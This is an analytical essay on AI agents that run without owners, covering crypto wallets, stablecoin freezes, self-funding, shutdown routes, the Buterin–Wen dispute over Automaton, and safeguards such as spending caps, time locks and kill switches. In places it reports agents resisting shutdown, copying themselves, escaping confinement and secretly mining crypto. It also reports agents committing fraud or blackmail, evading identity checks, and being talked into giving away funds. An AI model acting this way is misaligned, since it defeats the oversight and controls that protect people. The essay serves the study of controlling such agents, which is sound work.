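People readily call an agent ownerless when it is only unsupervised, anonymous, abandoned or unstoppable. An agent is unsupervised if nobody watches it or approves its actions. Lobstar Wilde was unsupervised when it gave away its tokens, but Pash could still change it or shut it down. An anonymous agent has an operator whom outsiders can't identify, as may be true of many wallets that pay through x402. An abandoned agent has an operator who could still take control with a key or a password but no longer does. Nobody can shut down an unstoppable agent, but it may well have an owner who collects its profits.

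| | Does anyone control it? | Does anyone answer for it? | Can anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | Yes, but they aren't watching | Yes | Yes |
| Anonymous | Yes | Only if someone identifies them | Usually |
| Abandoned | Someone could | Yes, if someone finds them | Yes |
| Unstoppable | Perhaps | Perhaps | No |
| Ownerless | No | No | Perhaps |

An agent with no owner could be very easy to stop. If the only administrator of a rented server dies and nobody else has the password, nobody controls the agent running on it, but the hosting company can shut the agent down in a moment.

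Whether anyone is responsible for an agent is partly a legal question. Courts don't hold software itself responsible, so they look for a person behind it. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against a chatbot's developers. By that reasoning, a developer who is alive and known may have to answer for an agent even after losing every key to it. Qu and colleagues expect developers to become harder to hold responsible once an agent has changed its own strategies and started copies of itself, because its behaviour may no longer resemble anything the developer wrote.

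Allen and colleagues describe a related gap in US financial rules. In 2013 FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime agency, classified businesses that exchange or administer crypto as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. Regulators have since concentrated on the places where crypto is converted into ordinary money, which an agent avoids if it earns and spends stablecoins without converting them. In 2019 FinCEN issued guidance that added mixers, services that hide where crypto came from, and prosecutors used this as their basis for charging Roman Storm over the mixer Tornado Cash. Allen and colleagues explain that the argument against him was based on his keeping the service running, not on his having written its code. If an agent keeps a service running by itself, the same argument would apply to the agent, which cannot be prosecuted.

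### When the owner dies

An agent can lose its owner without any new technology, most simply when the owner dies. Hu and Fangting's design fiction describes an agent that trades from its own wallet, pays for its own model and keeps running after its owner's death. An agent can also lose its owner if the owner loses the key, or if the owner is an online organisation whose members stop voting. The blockchain records none of these events. In the fiction, the owner's heir has the death certificate, the will and a court order, but nowhere to deliver them.

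In practice, the outcome would depend on who was paying and where the key was. If the model company charged the father's card, the agent would stop soon after the bank closed his account. Most agents today would probably stop this way. If the agent paid from its own wallet and the heir found a copy of the key on an old laptop, she could take over, and the agent would have been abandoned only for a while. But if the key existed only in a secure enclave, or in the father's memory, she might legally own the agent but have no control over it. With $10,000 in its wallet and costs of $24 a day, the agent could run for about fourteen months without earning anything.

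An agent that nobody controls could already operate until its savings run out. Hu and Fangting give no real example of an agent that has outlived its owner, but every part needed for one exists. It is harder to say whether one could last for years.

Hu and Fangting think an agent could run with no owner, but that its behaviour would change. With nobody to notice and correct its errors, they expect the agent's notes, its replacement models and the market it trades in to reshape its behaviour until it no longer fits the owner's goal. They call such an agent feral, by analogy with domestic animals that go wild, and point out that feral animals do harm because they are good at surviving, not because they are defective. Free-ranging cats, for example, kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States.

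The analogy assumes that the agent survives long enough to drift. A cat can feed and heal itself, but one overlong tool name left Lobstar Wilde idle until Pash restarted it. Hu and Fangting's evidence for drift comes from Spore.fun, where developers patched the agents throughout. An unattended agent in 2026 seems more likely to break down than to go wild, though this will become less true as agents get better at repairing themselves.

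Their fiction then addresses the problem with an invented Ethereum standard, dated 20 February 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir. When witnesses certify that the owner has died, the heir can claim the agent. If nobody claims it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool.

Hu and Fangting look for ways to attack their own rule, using language models to help play both attackers and designers. In some attacks, thieves bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and then take her agents. In others, they hide an owner's death and keep the proceeds. The worst problem is that a program that hands over valuable property when a particular person dies rewards anyone who kills that person. The designers respond with more witnesses, waiting periods and stricter proof that heirs are human. In the last round, an agent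 hires people to pass the identity checks for it and inherits itself by registering the resulting false person as its heir.

A register of agents could list a human owner who doesn't exist, so an agent with no owner could appear to have one. The register would also miss some agents, because nobody has to adopt a registration standard.

Other people might want their agents to outlive them. In *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, Hu and Long (2026) design a service in which a person writes a will with the help of an AI interviewer. After witnesses confirm the death, an agent starts up with the person's money and memories and carries out the will indefinitely. Any authenticated sign of life cancels the process. The agent spends only the return on its money, and anyone could add more. One participant from a Chinese family that honours its ancestors liked the idea of grandchildren sending an offering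 that the ancestor could really spend.

Hu and Long have put the interview and a simulation online, but their website never activates a will. Their design also lets the person say in advance who may end the agent. Whoever holds that power would be close to an owner, so the agent has no owner only if the person deliberately leaves the power to nobody.

### An argument with four premises

Several writers expect ownerless agents to appear even if no owner dies. Qu and colleagues call agents that cover their own costs and resist shutdown a near-term possibility. Allen and colleagues warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which they define as ones that nobody can shut down. Someone might release one on purpose, or an agent built to provide a service might escape its confinement and copy itself. In Bankless' *Haseeb Quereshi* (2026), a podcast interview, the investor Haseeb Qureshi of the crypto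 firm Dragonfly calls fully independent agents "pretty inevitable". He doesn't look forward to them, and compares them to plankton living on whatever spare resources they find.

None of them sets out the argument in quite this form, but it depends on four premises:

- An agent can hold money that nobody can take from it.
- It can buy computing and a capable model without identifying a person.
- It can earn enough to pay for them.
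- Nobody can stop it.

### Money that nobody can take

Nobody can close an agent's wallet, but the issuer of a stablecoin can freeze the coins in it. According to BlockSec, a blockchain security company, the smart contract behind Tether's USDT includes functions to unfreeze an address and to destroy the tokens held at a frozen one. Most freezes follow a request from a law enforcement agency.

Issuers use these powers often. AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025* counts 7,268 frozen USDT addresses, holding $3.29 billion, and 372 frozen USDC addresses, holding $109 million. The average is roughly $450,000 for a USDT address and $290,000 for a USDC one. A few very large balances may raise these averages considerably, but the figures suggest that issuers mostly pursue sums far larger than an agent selling data for a cent would earn.

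A small agent could still have its money frozen because of someone else's crime. Tether and Circle froze about $2.3 billion within hours after thieves hacked the exchange Binance (Daodu, 2026, *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*). That is about two-thirds of what AMLBot recorded for both companies in three years. Some of the frozen wallets didn't belong to the hackers, and Daodu warns that stolen money passing through an address can be enough to put it at risk. An agent that takes payments from strangers can't easily avoid this risk. BlockSec notes that Tether lifts freezes much less often than it imposes them. A person whose money is frozen can hire a lawyer and show who they are, but an agent with no owner has nobody to do this.

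The alternative is a coin that no company issues, such as ether, but its price moves a great deal. Suppose an agent that costs $24 a day needs a 90-day reserve, or $2,160. To still have that much after a 50% fall in the price of ether, it would need to start with $4,320 of ether. It could also swap only a week's money into a stablecoin at a time, so that a freeze would cost it $168. A current model could easily take these precautions, and they make the premise roughly true for an agent that can afford the larger reserve.

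Theft is a bigger threat to an ownerless agent than an issuer freezing its funds. Freysa and aixbt both sent their money to people who had found a way to instruct them. An ownerless agent would face the same attempts every day, and nobody would be there to move its keys after the first successful theft.

### Computing and a model without a name

Hu and Long conclude from services such as Venice and Phala that an agent can buy its own access to AI models today. This is true of open-weight models. For the strongest models, an agent with no named person behind it has to rely on a reseller.

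Open-weight models loosen this limit considerably, because if one host refuses the agent, another may run the same model. But running the largest of them is an expensive engineering project. A host can spread the cost over many customers, while an agent that set up a machine for its own use would have to pay for all of it, including the hours when it had no work. The agent would probably buy calls from a shared service or settle for a smaller model.

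Identity checks remain an obstacle to an agent that wants to move or copy itself. Allen and colleagues summarise two tests. Pan and colleagues found that existing models could create a separate working copy of themselves on the same machine. Black and colleagues found that models could do many of the tasks involved in spreading to other machines, such as renting servers from cloud companies, but couldn't complete the whole process and had particular trouble proving their identity. Both tests predate the strongest models of late 2026. Better models should do better on the technical steps, but not necessarily on identity checks, unless they forge a passport or pay someone to show theirs.

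The premise therefore holds for a reasonably good model but fails for the best ones. This matters a lot if the agent has to compete for work with people who can use any model they like, but it wouldn't matter if the agent only had to exist.

### Earning a living

In the known cases, the agents that received large sums got them from gifts and speculation. Those that tried to support themselves by working did badly. The first sale any OpenLife agent made on its own brought in $5.

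Qureshi argues that even much better agents would struggle to make a profit. An agent that does a job for a client is in effect reselling the model it runs on, and it can never charge more than the model costs because the client could buy the same model directly from a company like Anthropic. The agent could start a business, but a model with no unusual experience will come up with the same ideas as thousands of identical copies. It also cannot trade profitably, because if an ordinary model could make money that way, a trading firm like Jane Street would already be running 5,000 of them on faster connections.

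The trading argument is persuasive, and it fits the results of Kevin Xu's experiment. The argument about jobs is too broad. It would also imply that nobody could make money from a restaurant, since customers can buy the ingredients. People pay others to specify a job, check it and fix mistakes, even when they have the tools to do it themselves. Qureshi partly accepts this when he discusses Automaton, agreeing that an agent could eventually succeed if its creator's first instructions pushed it towards an idea that other agents hadn't tried.

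Evidence about freelance work has also changed quickly since he spoke in March 2026. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on projects that clients had paid human freelancers to do, in fields such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, and Qu and colleagues still cited that figure in April 2026 as evidence that agents struggled to earn. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

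Suppose a client pays $100 for a project, but only if the work is acceptable, and each attempt costs the agent $5. The agent then breaks even at a success rate of 5%. The rise in agents' success rates from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year would turn an average loss of $2.50 per attempt into an average profit of $36.30.

The index measures whether an agent can do a job once somebody has handed it over with a clear brief and the necessary files, not whether the agent can get the job. Sami lost every bid it made. Freelance platforms also want to know whom they are paying. The 41.3% score is from the best closed model. Anthropic's table put its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%, and an agent limited to open-weight models might well do worse than that.

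Hyperdimensional expects agents to bid down the price of online gig work until it pays only enough to keep them running. An agent earning that much would still break even.

Qureshi thinks independent agents would do better at crime, because "you cannot enforce the law against an AI agent". They work around the clock, write good code, play roles well and can't go to prison. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that keeps adjusting its methods to raise its income may discover that fraud pays better than honest work, even if its developer never intended this. Hyperdimensional adds that agents could cheaply search huge datasets for secrets and blackmail people with them. They could also hire people to do what they can't, since some websites already let agents pay humans for physical tasks.

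Crime would probably earn an agent more per hour than legal work, but it would also draw attention, and an agent depends on companies that respond to complaints. The police can't arrest a program, but they can ask a stablecoin issuer to freeze its money and a host to shut down its server, and victims can report its accounts. A human fraudster in a country that doesn't cooperate with foreign police is also hard to arrest, and can carry on after losing a server. For an agent with one copy and a small reserve, the added risk of being shut down might outweigh the extra income.

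### Switching it off

At the moment somebody can stop any agent whose workings are publicly known. Spore.fun's developers had a kill switch, X could have suspended the agents' accounts, and whoever owns a machine can unplug it even if it contains an enclave. An agent with no owner would escape only the first of these. The others would each have power over one part of it:

| Who | What they can take away | What the agent would then need |
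|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | The running program | A copy of its key and memory elsewhere, and another host |
| Model company or reseller | The model | Another model that can do the same work |
| Stablecoin issuer | The frozen money | Savings in another coin |
| Social media platform | The account and its followers | A new account and a new audience |
| Domain registrar | The web address | Another address, and a way to tell customers |

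No company on this list can cut off everything an agent needs, and the companies don't normally act together. An agent might therefore survive losing its suppliers one at a time, even if losing them all at once would shut it down. How long it lasted would depend mostly on how reliably it could replace them. Suppose it relies on four suppliers, and each has a 5% chance of cutting it off in any month. The chance of getting through a year without losing any is about 9%. If it can replace a lost supplier four times out of five, it has a 62% chance of surviving the year but only a 9% chance of surviving five years. If it can do so nineteen times out of twenty, its chance of surviving five years rises to 55%.

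These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on an ability that nobody has demonstrated in the wild. Losing a host differs from the other losses because a program that isn't running can't look for a replacement. The agent would need a second copy already running, or an arrangement that restarted it elsewhere.

Copies would make an agent much harder to stop, and Hyperdimensional describes a scenario in which groups of agents spread over dozens of cloud companies. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken out of their confinement and into other people's systems, but that full escape remained hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. Hyperdimensional goes further, suggesting that the best systems may already have the necessary abilities. Both could be right, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face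 did not try to copy themselves, and agents can have an ability before anyone sees them use it.

An agent can also stop working without anyone shutting it down. Qureshi says that a model left alone for a week early in 2026 would end up running in circles, and that owners woke to find their agents had spent $300 overnight on nothing useful. He expects this to pass, because the length of the tasks that models can complete is growing exponentially. Allen and colleagues cite the usual estimate, from the research group METR, that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of acceleration. But METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a person, and counts a model as able to do it if it succeeds half the time. An agent that must run for years would have to succeed more often than that at anything essential, so the trend is encouraging but doesn't directly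 show how long an agent could last.

The premise that nobody can stop the agent is therefore false as stated, and it is the furthest from true of the four. But an ownerless agent could keep running as long as nobody actually stopped it. A host has little reason to cut off a customer who pays on time and causes no complaints, and may never learn that no person is behind the account. An inconspicuous, honest agent selling weather data could run for a long time this way, and a software update would be more likely to stop it than the authorities would.

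The weakest premise for an unstoppable agent is the claim about shutdown, but for an agent that merely has no owner, it is income. No agent is known to have supported itself by working, and memecoin money depends on fame, which a quiet agent wouldn't have. Income is also the premise changing fastest, since the freelance success rate rose sixteenfold in thirteen months. Buying computing has become easier too, but more slowly. Holding money safely may have become slightly harder, judging by the speed of the Binance freeze.

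### Replies to the sceptics

Qu and colleagues consider five reasons for thinking that such agents will never matter, and reject them all.

One objection is that developers have no incentive to build an agent they can't control. Qu and colleagues answer that the main risks to a profitable agent come from platforms that suspend its accounts or change their rules, so an agent that depends less on them should earn more. This explains why a developer would want an agent less reliant on X or a cloud company, but not why they would give up their own key. Qu and colleagues also expect the first such agents to share their earnings with the developer. Their better answer is that some people release software as an experiment or out of conviction, as the early developers of Bitcoin did. Hyperdimensional describes meetings with people, some of them wealthy, who say they intend to release groups of independent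 agents.

They answer the objection that agents can't earn enough by arguing that an agent needs to be profitable only in one narrow field, or only some of the time. They are right, and the freelance figures have since strengthened their argument. An agent that sleeps between jobs has very low costs.

They also doubt that the threat of lawsuits would deter people, because the law needs an identifiable owner and an agent may outlast its owner's involvement. But somebody has to release every agent, and the threat has to deter that person before the release. Legal risk could deter a company or a researcher with a reputation to lose, but it would be much less likely to deter someone who acts anonymously or doesn't care about the risk, and releasing an agent is cheap.

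In their most important reply, Qu and colleagues accept that cloud companies, platforms and governments can hinder independent agents, but argue that agents can spread across providers and countries, so central control affects how common they are and not whether they exist. This is probably correct, but it concedes a great deal, since a single neglected program on a prepaid server would be enough to show that such agents exist. Whether ownerless agents become a nuisance or a danger depends on how many there are, how long they last and how good their models are. Control by companies affects all three because it keeps agents away from the best models, makes each move to a new host expensive, and reduces the number of customers who can pay them.

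Qu and colleagues argue that rare agents could still be important, and compare them with early computer viruses, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains, which all looked marginal at first. They are right that rare agents could matter, but their examples all later grew, and plenty of marginal software stayed marginal. Botnets in particular do their damage by using many computers at once. A single ownerless agent that can't copy itself could defraud people or hold a stolen fortune, and victims would have nobody to sue, but it would do about as much harm as one capable criminal. The comparison with viruses holds only if agents can pay for copies faster than others remove them, which depends on how much they can earn.

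## The dispute over building such agents, and proposed safeguards

Sigil Wen built Automaton so that agents would have to earn the money to keep running, and he expects AI agents to outnumber human internet users many times over. Two days after Wen announced the project, Vitalik Buterin told him on X that it was a mistake. Other developers had already sealed agents' keys in enclaves for their own reasons, and some had run into unforeseen problems.

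### Permission to act

Wen thinks that AI lacks permission more than ability. Conway Research complains that the world's most intelligent software "cannot buy a $5 server", although it could clearly carry out the steps. A person has to start it, approve what it does and pay for it. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) sets out the history Wen has in mind, in which people could at first only read the web, then publish on it, and then own things on it through crypto. In what Wen calls Web 4.0, programs will do all of this for themselves.

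Wen also claims that agents under this pressure will be useful. An agent that nobody pays runs out of credit and stops, so the agents that last should be the ones doing something people want. Most software faces a weaker test, since a company can fund a useless chatbot for years from its marketing budget. An agent that pays for its own model calls loses money whenever it does something pointless, and its sales quickly show whether anyone wants what it offers.

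Christopher reports that the technology executive Nader Dabit defended the project by arguing that crypto has mostly advanced through odd experiments that people released before anyone saw their point. Christopher partly agrees, and wants more such experiments, but in controlled settings. He suggests that Ethereum's developers build a sandbox for them.

Wen is partly right about permission. Sign-up checks kept the OpenLife agents off many sites, but sami also found no work on marketplaces meant for agents. Wu Shuo Blockchain cites Denis Romanovskiy, chief AI officer at Softswiss, who thought in February 2026 that weak planning, memory and tool use still limited how reliably an agent could work alone. Models have improved a good deal since then.

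The inference that an agent is useful because it earns money is weaker. In the known cases, most of the money that reached agents came from people betting on memecoins, and most of those people lost money. A payment shows that the payer expected to gain something, and victims of fraud expect that too. Wen answers that Automaton's constitution allows only honest work. But Conway Research describes an agent that is nearly out of credit as "seeking any path to revenue", so the incentive to cheat is greatest when an agent has least to lose.

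### Why developers sealed their agents

Hu and colleagues asked people who had deployed agents on blockchains and in enclaves why they did it. They held 13 interviews of 60 to 90 minutes each, recruiting participants by emailing known developers and asking them for referrals. They added transcripts of ten public talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 summit on Ethereum and AI agents, with speakers such as Buterin and Shaw Walters. One researcher sorted the transcripts into themes and colleagues reviewed the result. Nearly all the interviewees built, funded or studied such systems for a living, and the study included nobody whose only involvement was buying a token and losing money. It is therefore good evidence of what developers hope for, but much weaker evidence of what their agents deliver.

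The developers' main motive was distrust of people. One said that AIs won't trick people the way humans do. Another explained that traders trust an agent with its own keys because no human can dump its tokens on the market. Wanting this protection is reasonable in a business where insiders so often sell before other investors. Investors would gain a lot from a fund whose manager could not steal the money.

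Some also wanted freedom from censorship. A company that hosts an ordinary agent can edit it, silence it or close its account, and several interviewees saw blockchains and enclaves as a solution to this concentration of power.

Others hoped that communities would share ownership of agents and run them as a commons. One creator of a social app described agents that carry out a group's spending policy, so that "no one has to wake up at 3 a.m. to sign a transaction". Because the votes and payments are on the ledger, members can check whether the agent did what they had decided. A project called DeepGov uses "AI politicians" to help decide how to distribute grants. Each follows a written set of values, and anyone can read the text, trace edits to it and rerun the decisions.

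An agent that holds its own keys may still give away or sell its tokens, though. Lobstar Wilde gave its entire stock of LOBSTAR to a stranger, who sold it at once. An enclave prevents the developer from selling, but the agent can still sell the tokens or be talked into selling them. The claim that AIs don't trick people is also harder to defend since OpenAI's research model took someone else's wallet without permission in June 2026.

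Hu and colleagues identify a deeper conflict between infrastructure that nobody can tamper with and language models that make mistakes. Tomasz Stanczak, founder of the Ethereum company Nethermind, said at the summit that a smart contract is strict and almost never errs, while an agent built on a language model hallucinates and makes surprising decisions. Users can read in advance what a tamper-proof contract will do, but a tamper-proof agent is protected even when it acts unexpectedly.

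Interviewees reported that agents on the social app had published material that broke the community's norms and that nobody could delete. A Spore.fun developer recalled that opponents had filled an agent's X feed with posts about a particular token until the agent believed it owned the token. Another developer thought that his team remained legally responsible for an agent whose coin somebody else had launched, because the team controlled whether the agent kept running. According to Hu and colleagues, developers hadn't fully anticipated many of these problems before deployment.

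### Buterin's objection

Buterin replied to Wen on 19 February 2026. His post, quoted in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*, begins "Bro, this is wrong" and objects to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs". He means the time between an AI's action and the point when a person sees it and can correct it. An agent that calls its model once a minute makes about 10,000 calls between weekly checks. If an early mistake affects later calls, the person checking has far more to undo.

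Buterin wrote that long feedback distance currently produces "slop", or worthless content, that doesn't even entertain people well. Once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, he expects the same distance to raise the risk of an irreversible outcome that is bad for humanity. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* also reports his warning that even Wen would "deeply regret" such an outcome.

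He also denied that Automaton was sovereign, since it ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused Wen of encouraging people to ignore that kind of dependence. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* explains that giving an agent a wallet does not decentralise the model it runs on. This is correct, but it is in tension with the warning about danger, because the two companies' ability to cut an agent off is a safeguard. If Wen responded by switching to open-weight models on many independent machines, the agent would be more sovereign and harder to control.

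In January 2025 Buterin contrasted AI "done wrong", which creates independent life that copies itself, with AI "done right", which he compared to "mecha suits for the human mind". In a talk that Hu and colleagues transcribed, he described AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel. He has since discussed "sanctuary technology", systems that provide safety and help people coordinate without taking away their freedom, on the podcast *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026). On this view, the two objections are related, because a hidden dependence on a big company and an AI that nobody supervises are both ways for people to lose control. His position has shifted somewhat since 2014, when he described a program that would rent its own servers as an interesting thing to build.

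His remark about slop fits much of the record, including the agent that published 2,000 blog posts while trying to earn $200. He was less accurate about fun, because Truth Terminal attracted its audience by being funny, and so did Lobstar Wilde a few days after his post. The known agents were too weak to do much damage, so his prediction of danger remains untested.

The goal Wen chose gives it some support. Any agent with a goal has some reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't reach the goal once it has stopped. AI safety researchers worry about this as an unwanted side effect, whereas Automaton makes continued operation the purpose. Wu Shuo Blockchain argues that this may amplify an agent's preference for keeping its resources and avoiding shutdown, and Christopher finds it concerning because models have already made some effort to avoid being shut down.

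Wen's defenders can argue that customers shorten the feedback distance, because a buyer who gets a bad answer can stop paying within minutes, sooner than most managers would notice the problem. This is a good reply about the quality of what an agent sells, but customers don't correct harm to other people. Someone who buys cheap advertising from an agent has no reason to complain that it works by spamming strangers. Buterin's case is therefore strongest for agents whose work affects people who aren't paying for it.

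### Harms that depend on crypto

Marino and Juels argue that access to crypto creates ways for AI to do harm that an ordinary bank account doesn't. In their running example, an agent told to increase its holdings by any means launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, which pays early investors with later investors' money.

They call one of these routes to harm "autonomy". It arises because nobody can halt or reverse a crypto payment or, in most cases, delete a smart contract. Even if someone shuts the agent down, a pyramid scheme it launched stays on the blockchain and can keep attracting victims. Agents have already suffered irreversible losses. Lobstar Wilde couldn't take back its gift, and aixbt couldn't recover its 55 ETH, but no known agent has left a fraudulent contract running behind it.

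"Anonymity" comes from pseudonymous addresses. Investigators may be unable to tell which agent launched a scheme, or whether an agent launched it at all, and regulators can't judge how strict to be if they don't know how common such agents are. This uncertainty already exists, since an unidentified wallet is behind millions of x402 payments. No one has documented an agent that used anonymity to hide a crime, but this is weak evidence that none has, because a successful case would leave no sign of the agent.

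"Automaticity," as Marino and Juels call it, depends on self-executing contracts. People who would never trust an anonymous program might still work for it if a contract guarantees payment. An agent could therefore recruit accomplices, or buy computing from honest sellers who don't know what they are supplying. The offer could also stay open after the agent stops running. So far the only version is a harmless one, the picture-selling contract that pays any stranger who triggers its copying. A contract can pay only for results that it can check, directly or through a data feed, which rules out much of what a criminal would want done.

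Marino and Juels concede that Ethereum's participants reversed transactions at least once, that some contracts contain an escape hatch, and that the public ledger sometimes helps to expose its users. Critics may also object that crypto already causes these harms and that agents are only a new source of them. Marino and Juels reply that agents work at a larger scale, make more errors, and may seek money as a step towards some other goal.

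Marino and Juels make their most convincing point at the end of their reply, where they cite researchers at Alibaba who found that an agent under development had opened hidden network connections and begun mining crypto (using computers to earn new coins) without being told to. Operators therefore can't rely on withholding a wallet, because an agent may find another way to get crypto.

For this reason, Marino and Juels want developers to treat access to crypto as a "dangerous capability", the usual term for an ability that suggests a model could do great harm. Some tests for self-copying already check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet, but nearly any capable model could do that. Marino and Juels also propose watching what an agent does with money, especially whether it writes scam contracts or uses mixers to make its transactions hard to trace. This would reveal more than testing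 whether it can set up a wallet.

### Limits that an operator can set

Some safeguards depend on an operator who wants them, while others depend on outsiders who could impose them on an agent with no owner.

| Safeguard | What it needs | Would it bind an ownerless agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap or list of approved recipients | Rules that the model can't change | Only if the operator set it for good before leaving |
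| Revocable key | Someone with a higher key, who is paying attention | No |
| Time lock on large payments | Someone to cancel bad ones | It would delay payments but not stop them |
| Emergency stop in an enclave | A trigger in the sealed program | Yes, if the trigger is automatic or outsiders hold it |
| Register of agents | Sellers who turn away unlisted agents | Only where sellers do so |
| Checks by hosts and payment facilitators | Nearly all suppliers to take part | Partly |
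| Conditions on the money | An issuer that enforces them | Yes, for that issuer's money |

An operator can put a spending cap in the program around the model or in a smart contract that holds the agent's money. The contract is safer because its limit applies to anyone who has the key, while a thief who copies the key can bypass the program. A limit on SOL alone wouldn't have stopped Lobstar Wilde's gift, since the agent sent a memecoin. To limit every token by value, a contract needs a reliable source of prices, and there may not be one for a thinly traded memecoin.

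Spending caps slow a thief down but do not stop the theft. With a cap of $100 a day, someone who controls an agent for a month can take $3,000. A list of approved recipients prevents this for an agent that pays only its host and its model supplier. It works much less well for an agent that has to find new suppliers, and an independent agent must be able to replace suppliers it loses.

An ordinary Ethereum account has one key, which nobody can change, so an operator who suspects theft can only try to move the money before the thief does. A smart account, which is a contract that acts as a wallet, can give the agent a limited key that the owner can cancel with another key. Cancelling it doesn't recover money that has already left the account. According to ForkLog, on the day Buterin criticised Wen he was promoting EIP-8141, a proposal that would let smart accounts send transactions directly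 and support both key changes and payments that need several signatures.

With a time lock, the wallet's contract delays any payment above a threshold, and the owner can cancel it during the delay. The delay must be longer than the owner takes to notice a problem. Pash took more than six hours to notice that Lobstar Wilde had crashed, so a one-hour lock might have expired while he slept, but a 24-hour lock would probably have saved the tokens. The lock would rarely delay an agent's everyday purchases, because most x402 payments are for less than ten cents. It also needs a cap on total spending, or a thief could avoid the delay by splitting $10,000 into fifty payments of $200.

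Marino and Juels also suggest reversible transactions, and wallets that need a signature from a human or a more trusted agent. Reversible transactions help the payer but hurt sellers such as hosting companies, which can't be sure of keeping their money until the reversal period ends. Human signatures can fail as a safeguard because people approve things they don't understand, and Marino and Juels expect some agents to learn to exploit this.

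An agent could fund itself under all of these limits, earning its income and paying its bills without asking anyone, while its owner could still stop an unusual payment. But an operator may choose to leave the limits out, or may die and be unable to use them.

### Stopping a sealed agent

According to one of its developers, Spore.fun's server automatically stopped running an agent if its market value fell for two weeks, which triggered its "health score." This required no human judgment, but it measured popularity, so a fraudulent agent with a rising token would have passed.

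Hu and colleagues argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose of a sealed agent because it keeps a human in control, but that is too strong. The traders they interviewed feared that somebody would take the money. A switch that can halt the agent but can't redirect it or touch its wallet would still protect against that, and would remove only the agent's immunity from shutdown. The sealed program would also need a rule for where the money goes after a halt, since otherwise any funds that only the agent could spend would be lost.

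Several interviewees wanted a group to hold powers over an agent. One proposed "counselors" who could veto risky actions, and another described a group whose members jointly sign to approve an upgrade or freeze the agent. If three of five members must sign, one hostile member can't halt the agent alone, and the group can still act if two members disappear.

It is also technically very difficult to prove that an agent has been shut down for good, according to one interviewee. An enclave's signed report identifies the program running on one machine but gives no information about copies elsewhere. The better method is to control the agent's key. A Spore.fun developer described a key management system that governed updates and execution and could be controlled by a single key holder, a group or a vote of members. If that system refuses to release the key to any new machine, a copy can start but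 can't spend the agent's funds.

An expiry date would stop an agent even after its owner is gone. A sealed program could stop unless a person renewed it with a signature every month, and the agent could not remove this rule if nobody could change the program. TEE_HEE handed back its credentials after seven days, and Suzuki's prototype cannot take a step without a signed input from its operator, so such designs are feasible. Someone who wants to release an unstoppable agent would leave the rule out, but a host could refuse to run sealed programs without it, because the signed report and the published code let the host check before it rents out the machine.

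### Making sellers ask who is paying

A register of agents helps only if someone acts on it. ERC-8004, the voluntary standard for such registers, went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. RNWY, a registration service for people and AI agents, reports more than 24,000 registrations in the first week. Hu and colleagues describe a stricter proposal, "Know Your Agent", named after the "know your customer" rules for banks. Agents would register and build up a score for their behaviour, and the networks that rent them computing power could confine or exclude those with bad scores.

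An agent with a bad score can register again under a new address, so starting over has to cost something. ERC-8004 allows for deposits that an agent forfeits if validators find that its work was false. If an agent deposits $1,000 and validators catch half of all frauds, cheating costs it $500 on average, so a fraud that brings in $600 is still profitable. RNWY also cites Microsoft research in which fake social proof readily fooled AI agents, and such agents may be among the main users of these scores.

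Hosts and payment facilitators could ask every customer to name a responsible person. This would restrict agents that have no owner, but only if nearly all hosts and facilitators took part. A single facilitator that didn't ask would be enough to defeat the rule, and there are even more hosts than facilitators. Few companies make the strongest models, so the rule would be most effective if they and their resellers applied it. It would not affect open-weight models, and it would burden people with honest reasons for privacy. Marino and Juels warn that such measures would lose the blockchain community's support if the controls were excessive.

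Suppliers could also watch for behavior typical of agents without asking for names, as Marino and Juels propose for wallets and exchanges. This would be hard, since Hodge had difficulty telling agents from simple scripts.

The blockchain itself is poorly suited to checks on agents, and Buterin wants to keep it that way. The other proposal he promoted on 19 February, FOCIL, would randomly choose several extra participants for each block who can force transactions into it. ForkLog reports that, combined with EIP-8141, FOCIL would let any of 17 participants get a transaction in, almost certainly within one or two 12-second rounds, even if most of the others were hostile. The design would protect dissidents and privacy tools from censorship, but it would equally protect payments by the unsupervised agents Buterin objects to. His position therefore leaves the job of controlling such agents to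 wallets, hosts and model companies.

### Conditions on the money

Stablecoin issuers are better placed than validators to restrict such agents. Marino and Juels suggest that, besides freezing tokens, issuers could require proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint or face scan in a phone app, for transfers that look abnormal. An ownerless agent couldn't supply this proof honestly, though it might pay someone to. An agent that spends $24 a day in payments of a few cents would probably never trigger the check. Issuers could go further and write a contract that moves tokens only between addresses with a registered operator, but an agent could avoid it by holding ether instead.

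Since 30 December 2024, European Union rules have required crypto exchanges to collect information about both parties to a transfer. When a customer moves more than €1,000 to or from a private wallet, the exchange must also assess whether the customer controls that wallet. These checks could identify a person who funds an agent or cashes out its earnings. The rules don't cover payments made without an exchange or similar company, so they wouldn't affect an agent that earns USDC and pays its host directly.

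The GENIUS Act, which the United States passed in July 2025, applies more directly to the stablecoins an agent holds. It lets companies issue payment stablecoins only if they can carry out lawful orders to freeze, seize or destroy them, and it takes effect by 18 January 2027. Circle and Tether already freeze tokens, so the law mostly makes them legally required to do what they do now. An order needs a known address and a legal reason, and an agent's lack of an owner is not a legal reason.

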